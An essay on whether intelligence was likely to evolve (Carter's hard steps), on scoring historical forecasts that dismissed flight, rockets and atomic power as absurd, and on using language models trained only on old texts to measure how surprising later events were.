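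### Carter's hard steps

We can't infer how likely human intelligence was to evolve from how surprising it would have been. Brandon Carter tried to estimate that likelihood in a 1983 argument, which Mills and colleagues set out in detail.

Carter began with the coincidence that people appeared when the Earth was roughly five billion years old, while the Sun will shine steadily for about ten billion years in all. He assumed that the speed of evolution is unrelated to how long a star lasts. The average time that intelligence needs to evolve could then be almost anything, and was unlikely to be close to ten billion years. If it were much shorter, people should have appeared when the Earth was much younger, and Carter could think of no reason for a long delay. He concluded that it is much longer, so on most planets like Earth, the star would die before intelligence evolved. On the few planets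 where intelligence did evolve in time, by luck, it would tend to appear late in the star's life.

Carter blamed the long wait on one or more hard steps. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), a later paper of his, defines a hard step as an essential one that is "against the odds within the allowed time". The chance of completing *n* such steps by time *t* is roughly proportional to *tⁿ*. On the planets that succeed, the last step therefore comes, on average, this far through the time available:

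*n* ÷ (*n* + 1)

Suppose thousands of birdwatchers sit in separate hides from eight in the morning until eight at night, each hoping to see a rare eagle and then a rare owl. If each bird visits a hide about once a year, nearly all the birdwatchers will go home without seeing both. Among the few who see both in that order, the owl arrives on average at four in the afternoon, two thirds of the way through the day.

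People appeared about halfway through the Sun's life, so Carter first proposed only one or two hard steps, suggesting the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the development of the brain. Later models of the Earth's climate predict that land plants, and perhaps all life, will die out between 1 and 1.9 billion years from now. That puts people's arrival 70 to 80% of the way through the time available, which fits more hard steps. With four, for example, the arrival would come 80% of the way through on average. A single planet is too little evidence to settle the number.

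Mills and colleagues list five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, animals with many cells, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. The model predicts even spacing only on average, and luck should usually make some gaps much longer than others. If the model is right, four gaps would all fall within a factor of three of one another only about one time in ten, although its supporters count the even spacing as a success.

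### Other reasons for happening once

Carter's argument depends on the steps being improbable, and the main evidence for this is that each appears to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues give two other explanations. A step may have happened several times, with only one line of descendants surviving. Or the first success may have prevented others, by filling the available space or by changing the planet so that the step could not be repeated. They borrow the phrase "pulling up the ladder" for this second explanation.

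An amoeba called *Paulinella* makes the first explanation easier to believe. Plants and algae get their energy from sunlight using structures that descend from captured bacteria. Biologists long thought that a complex cell had captured bacteria in this way only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they realised that *Paulinella* had done something very similar with different bacteria, only 90 to 140 million years ago. *Paulinella* has three known species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived a billion years earlier and then died out, nobody would know that the event had happened twice.

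Human intelligence could also have arisen more than once. Neanderthals may have been as intelligent as modern humans, and researchers still debate whether modern humans drove them to extinction. But Neanderthals were such close relatives that they add little evidence about how often intelligence would evolve from a different starting point.

Mills and colleagues also offer the reason for delay that Carter couldn't think of. Judging by the highest places where people live permanently, humans need at least 53 to 59% as much oxygen as the air has today. The air reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of the Earth's history. Open fires need at least 88% of today's level. However easily intelligence evolves, people could not have appeared on a young Earth because the air had too little oxygen for them to breathe.

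This is a good answer to Carter's question, but he could ask the same question about oxygen, because there is no obvious reason for a planet's air to become breathable around the middle of its star's life. Mills and colleagues reply that oxygen may rise faster on other planets, so the Earth could be slow. They also admit that the rise of oxygen may itself have been unlikely, which would leave a version of the hard-steps model standing. They do not claim to have refuted Carter, or that *Homo sapiens* in particular was inevitable. Astronomers may eventually provide evidence, because if complex life is common, they should find oxygen in the air of many Earth-like planets.

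### Would it happen again?

Biologists had been arguing about a similar question without using Carter's reasoning. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to the animals of the Burgess Shale, about 500 million years ago, and letting it run again. He expected different animals to survive and thought human-like intelligence would almost certainly not evolve. Simon Conway Morris, who had studied the same fossils, reached the opposite conclusion in *Life's Solution* (2003), arguing that evolution repeatedly produces similar adaptations, so something like us was bound to appear.

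Conway Morris relied on convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits. Mills and colleagues note that eyes that form images may have evolved about 40 times, and the biologist Ernst Mayr concluded from this that evolving eyes is not at all improbable. Several parts of intelligence have also evolved more than once. Crows use tools, and so do octopuses, whose last common ancestor with mammals was probably a tiny and quite unintelligent sea worm.

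These examples are good evidence that evolution can repeatedly produce clever animals, but much weaker evidence that it can repeatedly produce animals whose technology keeps improving. Crows, for example, have not built on one another's inventions to develop anything as advanced as a steam engine. Australia and South America each spent tens of millions of years cut off from most of the world's other land animals, and neither produced an animal whose technology kept improving. Humans can't have prevented this, because they didn't exist for nearly all of that time. Mills and colleagues raise the possibility that an industrial civilisation existed hundreds of millions of years ago and left no traces that geologists could recognise. Technology would then have arisen more often than it seems, but nobody has evidence that such a civilisation existed.

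Richard Lenski and his students have rewound evolution on a small scale. In 1988 Lenski started twelve identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, and the team froze samples as they evolved. After about 31,500 generations, one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which *E. coli* normally can't do. The team restarted that population from its frozen samples. A few of the new populations also evolved the ability, but only those that started from generation 20,000 or later. Some earlier change had made the later one possible. This supports Gould's view that history matters, at least for bacteria in flasks, and it means that the chance of an outcome depends on the point from which evolution is replayed.

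Yudkowsky's dialogue is set very late in evolutionary history, when the hominids are already talking, so any hard steps on the way to talking apes are behind them. Even if human intelligence was as rare as Carter thought, these hominids could still have had a good chance of building machines. They could also have died out first, as every other species of hominid did. The Skeptic is mainly wrong about how fast and how far talking animals could go, and Carter's argument has little bearing on that.

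The dispute matters more for someone who observed the Earth 600 million years ago, when there were hardly any brains, and heard a description of a city. If Carter is right, almost no planet in that condition would ever have had a city, so an observer who dismissed the idea would have been right about nearly all of them but wrong about Earth. If Mills and colleagues are right, the observer would have been wrong much more often.

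## Inventions that were called impossible, and how to score such verdicts

Newspapers and magazines recorded what people thought about radio, aeroplanes, rockets and atomic power before anyone had made them work. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky appealed to this record to claim that the absurdity heuristic has done "worse than maximum entropy" over the last few centuries. Maximum entropy here means giving every possible answer the same probability, 50% on a yes-or-no question, as someone with no idea which was right would do. If he is right, someone in 1900 who answered "50%" to every question about strange future inventions would have made better forecasts than someone who called them all absurd.

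He did not score any forecasts, and his only historical example was a criminal trial.

### Lee de Forest's radio telephone

Lee de Forest invented the Audion, a vacuum tube that could amplify weak electrical signals, and was a director of a company that sold shares in radio telephones. Futility Closet's *Collared* (2008) tells the story much as Yudkowsky did. A district attorney accused de Forest of "absurd and deliberately misleading statements" for telling newspapers that the human voice would cross the Atlantic before many years. In 1915, AT&T engineers transmitted a voice from Arlington, Virginia, to the Eiffel Tower, using tubes developed from the Audion. *Collared* wrongly credits de Forest with the transmission.

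Newspapers of the time describe a more ordinary fraud case. According to the Atlanta Constitution's *Lee De Forest Under Arrest* (1912), the charges were that De Forest and his partners had told buyers their dividends came from commercial profits, and had made false statements about the commercial value of the radio telephone. The New York Times' *Jury Told of Fraud in Radio Telephone* (1913) reports the prosecutor's opening speech, in which he said the company had funded its 12% dividends by selling more shares. The share price had risen to $30 when the US Navy fitted the telephones to a fleet it was sending round the world, but the selling agent passed on only $5 a share, and the Navy found the telephones useless. The report doesn't mention voices crossing the Atlantic.

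*Telephone Failed to Work* reports that a naval officer who had sailed with the fleet later testified that the telephones had done very badly in tests. People also had good reason to distrust the industry, because stock fraud was especially common among radio companies in those years, according to United States Early Radio History. The jury acquitted de Forest, but it convicted three other defendants, according to the encyclopaedia article *Lee De Forest*.

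If the famous quotation is genuine, the prosecutor was wrong about sending speech across the Atlantic. He was also wrong about the Audion if he called it worthless, as *Electronics Pioneer Lee De Forest* (Levine, 1964) reports. But an investor who thought the whole venture absurd would have kept his money. For rejecting both claims, he would score badly on "speech will cross the Atlantic within a few years" and well on "these shares are worth $30".

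### Simon Newcomb's flying machine

In September 1901, Simon Newcomb, an astronomer and one of the best-known American scientists of his day, argued in *Is the Airship Coming?* that a machine heavier than air could not carry a man unless someone discovered a new metal or a new force. His main reason was that weight grows faster than wing area. If an inventor doubles every dimension of a flying machine, it weighs eight times as much but has only four times as much wing to hold it up. Small machines therefore have the advantage, and he expected that a watchmaker would build the first successful one and that it would carry "nothing heavier than an insect".

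Newcomb went further in an essay that appeared on 22 October 1903, according to Today in Science History, and later in his *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). He now thought that "no possible combination of known substances" and known machinery would let men fly long distances, and that this had been demonstrated as completely as any physical fact could be. He added that a pilot who slowed down to land would fall, and that any engine failure would be fatal.

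Eight weeks later, the Wright brothers made four flights at Kitty Hawk, the longest lasting 59 seconds. Newcomb could have replied that none of them covered a long distance, but in 1905 the brothers flew 24 miles in a machine made of wood, cloth, wire and ordinary metal.

Newcomb's law about weight and wings is correct, but it applies only when the larger machine has the same design as the smaller one. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed this out, and Newcomb granted it. The Wrights put one wing above another, which doubled the area without doubling every dimension. Newcomb had also calculated that a flat surface ten feet square could carry a man at a few hundred feet per second. The Wrights' wings had about five times that area, so their machine could fly at less than half the speed and land more gently. As for engine failure, Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 flights in Germany in gliders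 with no engine, although the last one killed him. Someone who knew all this in 1903 could have found Newcomb's mistake.

He expected the future to surprise him, but he was still far too sure about flight. He thought physicists might one day learn to control gravity, and he expected the twentieth century to bring results more surprising than the airship. He also noted that a wise person in 1800, asked to imagine the coming century, would probably have predicted flying machines but not the railway or the telephone.

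### Robert Goddard's rocket

In January 1920, reporters learned that Robert Goddard, a physicist at Clark College in Massachusetts, had suggested sending a rocket to the Moon. According to StarDate, the rocket would carry a small explosive charge that astronomers could see go off. The headlines collected by Clark University include "Modern Jules Verne Invents Rocket to Reach Moon". By February, reporters had changed the story to a rocket carrying passengers to Mars.

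The New York Times responded on 13 January with an editorial that was less hostile than its reputation suggests. Althouse's *50 years ago today, The New York Times withdrew its 1920 article* (2019) reprints text in which the writer called the rocket practicable and promising for exploring the upper atmosphere, though he worried that the instruments would drift away on their parachutes. He objected to sending it to the Moon because, according to a longer extract in *A Severe Strain on the Credulity*, he thought a rocket outside the air could not speed up by firing more charges. He joked that Goddard seemed not to know about "the need to have something better than a vacuum against which to react".

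A rocket pushes against its own exhaust, so it doesn't need air. In the same way, a woman in a rowing boat who throws a heavy bag off the back would move forward even if there were no air. Both follow from laws Newton published in 1687. Goddard had also fired small rockets in a vacuum chamber and described the results in the report that started the fuss.

In 1926 Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket, which climbed 41 feet and flew for two and a half seconds, according to Pillar to Post (2017). The Times did not print a correction until 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 left for the Moon. *So the NYEffin' Times had a slight problem with science* (2009) reproduces the correction, which states that further investigation had "confirmed the findings of Isaac Newton".

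The writer who rejected the Moon rocket in 1920 relied on a wrong causal model as well as the idea's strangeness. The model made him more confident than strangeness alone would have.

### Rutherford's moonshine

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, gave a talk in Leicester on 11 September 1933. The Times of London reported him as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine" (quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23*, 2011). The New York Herald Tribune printed the headline "Atom Powered World Absurd, Scientists Told" (cited in Today in Science History).

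Backreaction, a physics blog, defends the remark. Rutherford was discussing experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms. When a proton split a lithium nucleus, it released at least thirty times as much energy as the proton had carried. But far fewer than one proton in a million split a nucleus, and the rest wasted their energy, so the process used much more energy than it produced. Rutherford's remark was right about proton beams, but as The Times reported it, he was dismissing every way of getting power from atoms.

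The remark annoyed the physicist Leo Szilard. A commenter under the post retells how Szilard thought of using neutrons later in 1933, while waiting at a traffic light in London. Neutrons have no electric charge, so the nucleus does not repel them. If each neutron that struck a nucleus released two more, the reaction would keep going without a beam. Nobody yet knew of a nucleus that would do this. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that uranium could split, and physicists in Chicago ran the first reactor four years later.

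Rutherford may not have meant what he said. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and deliberately played down the prospect because he feared it would lead to a new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* similarly describes him as afraid that people would release this energy before they had learned to live in peace. Some commenters under Backreaction's post were not convinced. If Jenkin is right, we can't infer Rutherford's credence from the remark, so it makes no sense to score it.

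### Failures of nerve and of imagination

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke divided such mistakes into two types in his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*. In a failure of nerve, a forecaster has all the necessary facts but won't accept the conclusion they support. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts, but a crucial fact is still undiscovered and the forecaster hasn't allowed for that possibility.

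Clarke classed Newcomb's verdict as a failure of nerve, and the evidence from gliders supports him. He classed Rutherford's as a failure of imagination, which fits if Rutherford was sincere, since nobody had yet found that uranium splits. The New York Times verdict is closer to a failure of nerve, but that term is unfair to its writer, who was bold but had his physics wrong. The verdict of de Forest's prosecutor is the hardest to classify. The tube that would carry speech across the Atlantic already existed, but engineers were only beginning to understand how well it could amplify, and de Forest didn't fully understand it himself.

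The two failures need different remedies. Newcomb could have found his error by checking his calculations against a glider. No calculation would have led Rutherford to a reaction that nobody had seen, so he could only have left some probability for discoveries, perhaps by saying that there was no known way to get power from atoms. Newcomb did allow for discoveries, such as new forces and metals, but he mistakenly decided that flight was impossible without them.

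### When the sceptics were right

These four cases are famous because the sceptics were wrong. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post made this objection, calling the absurd things that later happened a "highly self-selected sample". The commenter remembered a list of predictions from 1900 about the coming century, perhaps half of which had come true, and doubted that the absurdity heuristic would do worse than maximum entropy across all the predictions made at the time.

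The objection is strong. If someone collects only claims that came true, a forecaster who gave each a 50% chance will always beat one who gave each 1%, and a forecaster who believed every claim will beat them both. The collection would look the same whether half of all absurd claims came true or only one in a thousand.

Sceptics have also been right many times. Newcomb recalled that Congress once paid for a party to go to Texas and bombard the sky with dynamite to make rain. People ridiculed the scientists who called this absurd, but the scientists were right. The inventor Buckminster Fuller predicted that people would travel by radio, reasoning that atoms and radio waves both have frequencies. In 2001 the futurist Ray Kurzweil wrote that within ten years, life expectancy would be growing by more than a year every year. The science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein expected medicine to conquer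 cancer, tooth decay and the common cold. Anyone who called these predictions absurd when they were new has been right so far, but people rarely tell stories about correct dismissals.

### Grading old forecasts

A fairer test is to choose forecasts without looking at how they turned out, then grade all of them. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) graded five works from 1991 to 2000, including a thriller, that described warfare in about 2020. Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, did the same for Heinlein, Clarke and Isaac Asimov. The results appear in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) and in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), an essay by Holden Karnofsky, who commissioned the work. The same year, the programmer Dan Luu graded people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists.

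| Forecasts | Number graded | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Military technology, information (Kott and Perconti) | 38 | 87% |
| Military technology, physical (Kott and Perconti) | 43 | 65% |
| Asimov (Leech) | hundreds for the three writers together | about 50% |
| Clarke (Leech) | as above | about 50% |
| Heinlein (Leech) | as above | about 35% |
| Patrick Dixon (Luu) | not all were clear enough to grade | 10% |
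| Ray Kurzweil (Luu) | a list that others had counted as 147 | 7% |
| Michio Kaku (Luu) | not all were clear enough to grade | 3% |

Much of the spread in scores comes from how people graded the predictions. Kurzweil's supporters counted 127 of his 147 predictions (86%) as correct or nearly so. Luu checked the same list and got 7%. They can't both be using a sensible standard, and a reader who hasn't gone through the list has no easy way to tell which score is more accurate.

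Kott and Perconti's scoring was generous in some ways. Their ten assessors, all senior US Army scientists, made 637 judgments and could give partial credit. A technology counted if it was on sale, had passed its tests or was in experimental use anywhere in the world. Where a forecaster had written that something might appear if research went well, Kott and Perconti shortened this to a plain prediction that it would appear, which could also hurt a careful forecaster. Some of the 81 forecasts were predictions that a technology would not arrive, and some contradicted each other. In one, aircraft would shoot down other aircraft with lasers, while another ruled out laser weapons on aircraft and ground vehicles.

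They also describe a much harsher study by Fye and colleagues (2013), who found that only 14% of forecasts for eleven or more years ahead had succeeded. Fye's team counted a forecast as right only if the event came close to the predicted date. An event predicted 20 years ahead had to happen between year 14 and year 26. In Kott and Perconti's study, a technology that had arrived fifteen years early still counted as a success.

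Accuracy also depends on the field. A 2002 study of forecasts made in 1967 about the year 2000 found that about 80% of those on computing and communications were right, compared with fewer than half of those in other fields. Computers had been getting cheaper and better for years, so forecasters had a trend to extend. Kott and Perconti found a similar difference between forecasts of information technology and physical technology.

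Arb's review is probably the least biased toward forecasters who turned out to be right. Karnofsky chose the three writers because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction, which has little to do with whether their predictions came true. Arb then searched 475 files, about a third of the writers' nonfiction, and ignored the novels. Leech concluded that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Luu also took his futurists from an existing list, but he added some better forecasters from memory, and he admits that this could bias the comparison. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, got everything right, mostly by betting against other people's bad predictions.

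None of these studies measured how often absurd claims come true, because none recorded which forecasts had sounded absurd when they were new. Arb rated each prediction for difficulty, from things already generally known to things with no trend to extrapolate from, but a difficult prediction may not sound absurd. The studies also started from written forecasts, and Kott and Perconti point out that they did not count technologies that arrived without anyone in their sources predicting them. Nobody appears to have tested Yudkowsky's claim directly, which would require collecting predictions that people called absurd at the time, including all the forgotten ones, and finding what share came true.

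### What a verdict of "absurd" costs

Even without that share, one can work out how high it would have to be for Yudkowsky's claim to hold. Adding up the surprisal of each outcome gives a forecaster's total log score, and a lower total is better. If a share *r* of claims come true and the forecaster gives each of them a credence *p*, the average cost per claim is

*r* × log₂(1/*p*) + (1 − *r*) × log₂(1/(1 − *p*))

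Suppose people call ten claims absurd and one comes true. A person who gave each claim a 1% chance gets a log-score penalty of 6.6 bits for the one that came true and almost no penalty for the other nine.

| Credence in each claim | Cost if none of ten comes true | If one does | If two do | Does worse than 50% when more than this share come true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 bits | 10 bits | 10 bits | – |
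| 10% | 1.5 bits | 4.7 bits | 7.9 bits | 27% |
| 1% | 0.1 bits | 6.8 bits | 13.4 bits | 15% |
| One in ten thousand | almost 0 | 13.3 bits | 26.6 bits | 7.5% |

A commenter under Yudkowsky's post worked out part of this. The commenter argued that if "absurd" means 1% and one absurd claim in ten comes true, the sceptic loses more on that claim than he gains on the other nine, compared with someone who said 10%. This is correct, since he loses 3.3 bits and gains about 1.2. But he still does better than someone who said 50%, whereas Yudkowsky claimed he would do worse.

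A verdict of 1% scores worse than the maximum-entropy forecast of 50% only if more than about 15% of the claims come true. By Luu's grading, well under 15% of Kurzweil's predictions did, so a sceptic who gave each of them 1% would have lost about half a bit per prediction, compared with a full bit for someone who said 50%. Well over 15% of Heinlein's came true, and the same sceptic would have lost an average of 2.3 bits on each. But Heinlein's predictions included obvious ones, such as that nobody would travel through time, which a sceptic would not have called absurd. Predictions that did sound absurd probably came true less often than predictions overall, though we can't tell from the studies how much less often.

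The probability that maximum entropy gives an outcome depends on how many possibilities the forecaster lists, so it isn't always 50%. Suppose someone in 1900 lists twenty ways that most people might cross the Atlantic in 1970. If she has no idea which is right, she gives each of them 5%, and if she thinks of another twenty, she gives each 2.5%. Her probability for the aeroplane would then be close to the sceptic's.

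This leaves little support for the claim that people would generally have done better to say "I don't know", if that means giving every absurd prediction an even chance. But Yudkowsky also wrote that people using the heuristic had ruled out what actually happened as far too absurd to consider, and this claim has better support. Suppose 100 unrelated predictions sound absurd and each has a 3% chance of coming true. It is sensible to doubt each one, but there is a 95% chance that at least one will come true, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the future will contain nothing absurd.

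Forecasters can also avoid the worst mistakes while giving up very little. If Newcomb had given long-distance flight a 10% chance, he could have published nearly all the same doubts, and his penalty after the Wrights succeeded would have been 3.3 bits. He wrote as if its impossibility were as certain as any fact in physics. If that meant a credence of one in a million, his penalty was 20 bits.

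## Measuring past surprise with language models trained on old texts

Newcomb never put a number on his doubts about flight, so anyone who scores him has to guess one from his prose. A language model, by contrast, assigns a probability to each way a text might continue, based on the text it was trained on. If it was trained only on text from before 1914, it should contain nothing about the First World War, and a researcher can measure how improbable it makes a sentence about the war. Such a model might substitute for Fischhoff's foresight group for fairly recent inventions and events.

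The AI researcher Owain Evans gave the name "vintage language models" to models whose training text stops at a past cutoff date. *Vintage Large Language Models* suggests cutoffs from 2019 back to 1900 and even AD 200. By 2026 several teams had built such models, mostly with cutoffs in the 19th or early 20th century.

### Bits per byte

Suppose a text begins "The ship sailed from Liverpool to New", and a model gives "York" a probability of one half and "Zealand" one eighth. "York" then has a surprisal of one bit and "Zealand" three. Adding up the surprisal of each piece gives the surprisal of the whole sentence. Long sentences cost more bits than short ones, so researchers divide by length:

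bits per byte = surprisal of the text in bits ÷ length of the text in bytes

In plain English text, each letter, space or punctuation mark takes up one byte. A sentence of 100 bytes with a surprisal of 120 bits therefore averages 1.2 bits per byte. A model that always gave all 256 possible bytes the same probability would score 8. Dividing by bytes lets us compare models that split text into pieces of different sizes.

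### Talkie and TypewriterLM

Talkie, a language model released in April 2026, has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports the model's bits per byte on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times feature "On This Day". Average bits per byte rose for events after 1930, most of all in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

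TypewriterLM, which followed in June, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on text from 1700 to 1913. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tests TypewriterLM and talkie on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the last four centuries, and compares them with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a modern model from Meta.

| Model | Cutoff | Bits per byte, events before the cutoff | Bits per byte, events after it | Extra bits for a 100-byte description |
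|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 37 |
| Talkie | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 36 |

The last row is based on only 38 events after Llama's cutoff, so it is weak evidence. Llama is more useful as a check on the other two models. Its bits per byte stayed roughly level from decade to decade and fell slightly for recent events. Descriptions of the 1950s are therefore harder to predict only for models whose training text ends before then.

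### What the extra bits pay for

If a 100-byte sentence has a surprisal 0.4 bits per byte higher than another sentence of the same length, its total surprisal is 40 bits higher, so the model gives it a probability about a trillion (2⁴⁰) times lower. This does not show that the event would have seemed a trillion times less likely to people in 1913.

The "before" column shows that these bits don't measure credence in the event. Talkie needs about 114 bits for a 100-byte description of an event from before 1931. If those bits measured credence, talkie would assign a probability of about 2^-114 even to events in the history books it was trained on. Most of the bits come from the many other things the sentence could have been about and the many other ways to word it. A sentence can also be improbable because it is too obvious to write down, such as one saying that a shop had a floor.

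Wording raises surprisal more for events after the cutoff, because later events come with new words. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and compared 14 terms from the period with 14 later ones, each in a sentence in the style of the time. For the largest model, surprisal was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on the later terms. The Polish for "second world war" had a surprisal of only 0.73 bits per byte, because each of its words was ordinary in 1900. "NKWD", the Polish abbreviation for Stalin's secret police, had 8.17, slightly above the 8 bits per byte of random guessing. This difference doesn't show that a secret police force was harder to foresee than the Second World War.

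Penicillin, whose Polish name was on one of Kocur's lists, shows the same problem. Alexander Fleming coined the word in 1929, so a model trained on text up to 1913 has to predict it letter by letter, and its surprise at each letter adds to the total. The word would score as surprising even though a doctor in 1913 might have found a medicine made from mould quite easy to believe in.

Luo and colleagues scored the year along with the description, and a phrase like "This took place in 1964" is rare in books printed before 1914. Some of the rise in surprise after the cutoff probably comes from the dates alone.

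Writing style also affects a model's accuracy, even on everyday subjects. Luo and colleagues rewrote part of a modern test in the prose of the 1800s. In the test, a model picks the most sensible ending for an everyday scene, such as someone cooking or fishing. After the rewrite, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from about 36% to 40%, while GPT-2 XL's, a model trained on web text, fell from 48% to 41%.

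Besides new words and old-fashioned prose, how closely a word relates to the topic can also distort a model's probabilities. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 modern language models on pairs of sentences that differed in one word. One sentence described an unlikely event, such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", and the other described an impossible one, with "brake" in place of "explorer". When the impossible sentence used a word related to the topic and the unlikely one didn't, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. Bigger models were often worse. So a model may give a higher probability to the sentence that describes the less likely event, even when both sentences are in ordinary modern English.

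### Leaks

A vintage model is free of hindsight only if its training text contains no later information, which is hard to ensure. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. The 13-billion version still contains some information about the Second World War and the division of Germany. Such leaks should reduce the bits of surprise measured for later events. If they mostly concern the 1930s and 1940s, they could partly explain why talkie's scores climbed most in the 1950s.

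Luo and colleagues traced some leaks to their source. An early version of TypewriterLM could explain the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because its training text included a recent volume of the Journal of the House of Representatives. The library had dated the volume to 1789, the year the series began.

In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) tried to train a model on Chinese text from before 1840, but later text leaked in. Liu first dated each book by the earliest dynasty name in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth century, because his surname is also the name of a dynasty. When Liu gave the resulting model a list of reign names ending with that of the emperor on the throne in 1840, it ranked the first character of his successor's reign name as the most probable next character.

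Even a library in which every text was correctly dated would contain some hindsight, because people kept and scanned the books that later generations cared about. A pamphlet on flying machines, for example, had a better chance of surviving once there were aeroplanes. *Vintage Large Language Models* calls this a "shadow of the future" on past data.

### Weak recall

Researchers can check whether later information leaked into a model's training text by asking the model about later events, but this works only if the model is good at recalling what it was trained on. Luo and colleagues asked each model to explain 1,744 of their events and say when they happened. To pass, an answer needed the right year and a correct fact that wasn't in the question.

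The best version of TypewriterLM passed on 6.2% of events before its cutoff, and talkie passed on 34.5%. No model passed on more than 0.1% of events after its cutoff. This low rate is reassuring about leakage of later text into talkie's training data, but much less so for TypewriterLM, because a model that fails on 94% of events before its cutoff would also fail on most events that leaked in.

Weak recall also makes these models poor stand-ins for an informed person. An engineer in 1913 would have known about the Wright brothers' flights and could have reasoned from them to larger aeroplanes. A model that can't recall those flights may consider an airliner improbable for the same reason it would consider the flights improbable.

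### A rise that follows the documents

Liu then re-dated the Chinese books, removed most of the later material and trained a new model, Lüshi-1840, with 983 million parameters. Liu tested it on official annals, compiled between 1914 and 1927, that narrate the years 1645 to 1911 in order. Liu divided the model's bits per character by those of a modern model, so that passages that are hard for any model would not distort the result.

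The ratio was 0.96 for events up to 1820 and 1.33 for events after 1840, a rise of 38%. In modern general-purpose models, the ratio changed by no more than about 1%. But it also rose by 9% to 20% in other models trained on older Chinese text, whatever their cutoff. The rise was 9% in one model even though its training text came from a collection that included the annals. A rise around a model's supposed cutoff is therefore weak evidence that its training text stops there, and even weaker evidence that the events were unexpected.

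Liu then trained smaller models on different texts. One used text up to 1840, like Lüshi-1840, and its ratio rose by 33%. Another used the same text plus 2.7% more, mainly the court records of the five later reigns, and its ratio rose by only 16%. The two models scored almost the same on every decade up to the 1810s, and their scores diverged in the 1820s, where the added records begin.

The compilers of the annals had worked largely from court records like these. A model trained on the records will therefore predict the annals better. But the records Liu added did not make the events of the 1850s themselves any more foreseeable, so the rise is mostly due to which documents are missing.

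This also applies to talkie and TypewriterLM. A model could have learned about events before its cutoff but not about later ones, so the score should go up after the cutoff even if every later event was easy to foresee. Measuring past surprise would require comparing later developments with one another, or with things that never happened.

### Does the model speak for its period?

Such a test would also need a model that represents what people of the time thought. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930 and took nearly all the right answers from texts of the period. For example, they asked what an Indian nationalist writing in 1922 would have said about Thomas Macaulay's role in bringing Western education to India. They checked whether a model gave the real answer a higher probability than several wrong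 or anachronistic ones.

Talkie did better on this than any other model scored the same way, including one with more than five times as many parameters. It also beat a model with the same design that its makers had trained on web text. On questions with a missing phrase or sentence, talkie chose correctly 39.5% of the time and the web-trained model 18.2%. But when models had to write their own answers, the ones trained only on historical text did much worse than commercial models.

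Talkie's probabilities are probably a better guide to its period than its answers in conversation. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks our world looks like in 2026*, talkie's description of 2026 had steamships linking London and New York in ten days, though the fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in five. Its output also described a second world war as unlikely, although details of that war had leaked into its training text.

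Other vintage models give equally fluent answers about things missing from their training text. Asked when the Berlin Wall fell, Kocur's largest model answered 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a model on text from 1800 to 1875, and it explained a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". These answers show something about the language of the time, but they are no use as forecasts.

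### A test with matched pairs

A better test would use pairs of sentences, one about something that happened after the cutoff and one about something that didn't, both in words that people used before it. For a model of 1913, a pair might be:

- Before the century is out, men will walk upon the Moon.
- Before the century is out, men will walk upon Mars.

Both sentences would have sounded absurd in 1913, but only the first came true. Neither contains a new word, and they differ only in their endings, so the style and most of the wording cancel out in a comparison.

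The scores for the endings still need correcting, because writers mention some places more often than others. The tester could put the same words into a neutral sentence about an astronomer pointing his telescope. Suppose "the Moon" scores 6 bits in the walking sentence and "Mars" scores 9, while in the telescope sentence they score 3 and 5. The Moon's advantage is three bits in the first sentence and two in the second. The one-bit difference means that the model gives a walk on the Moon about twice the probability of a walk on Mars, relative to how often people wrote about each. Michaelov and colleagues' results suggest that one neutral sentence won't always be enough, so each pair should have several versions.

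A writer who invents false developments while knowing what really happened may unintentionally make them sillier than the true ones, and the model would then seem better at prediction than it is. It would be safer to use failed predictions published before the cutoff, and to keep those publications out of the training text. An editor who doesn't know which predictions came true could then put all the sentences into the same style.

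With 400 pairs, a model that couldn't distinguish true developments from false ones would give the true one the higher probability about half the time, with a margin of error of five percentage points. A modern model should do far better on the same pairs, and if it didn't, the sentences would be flawed.

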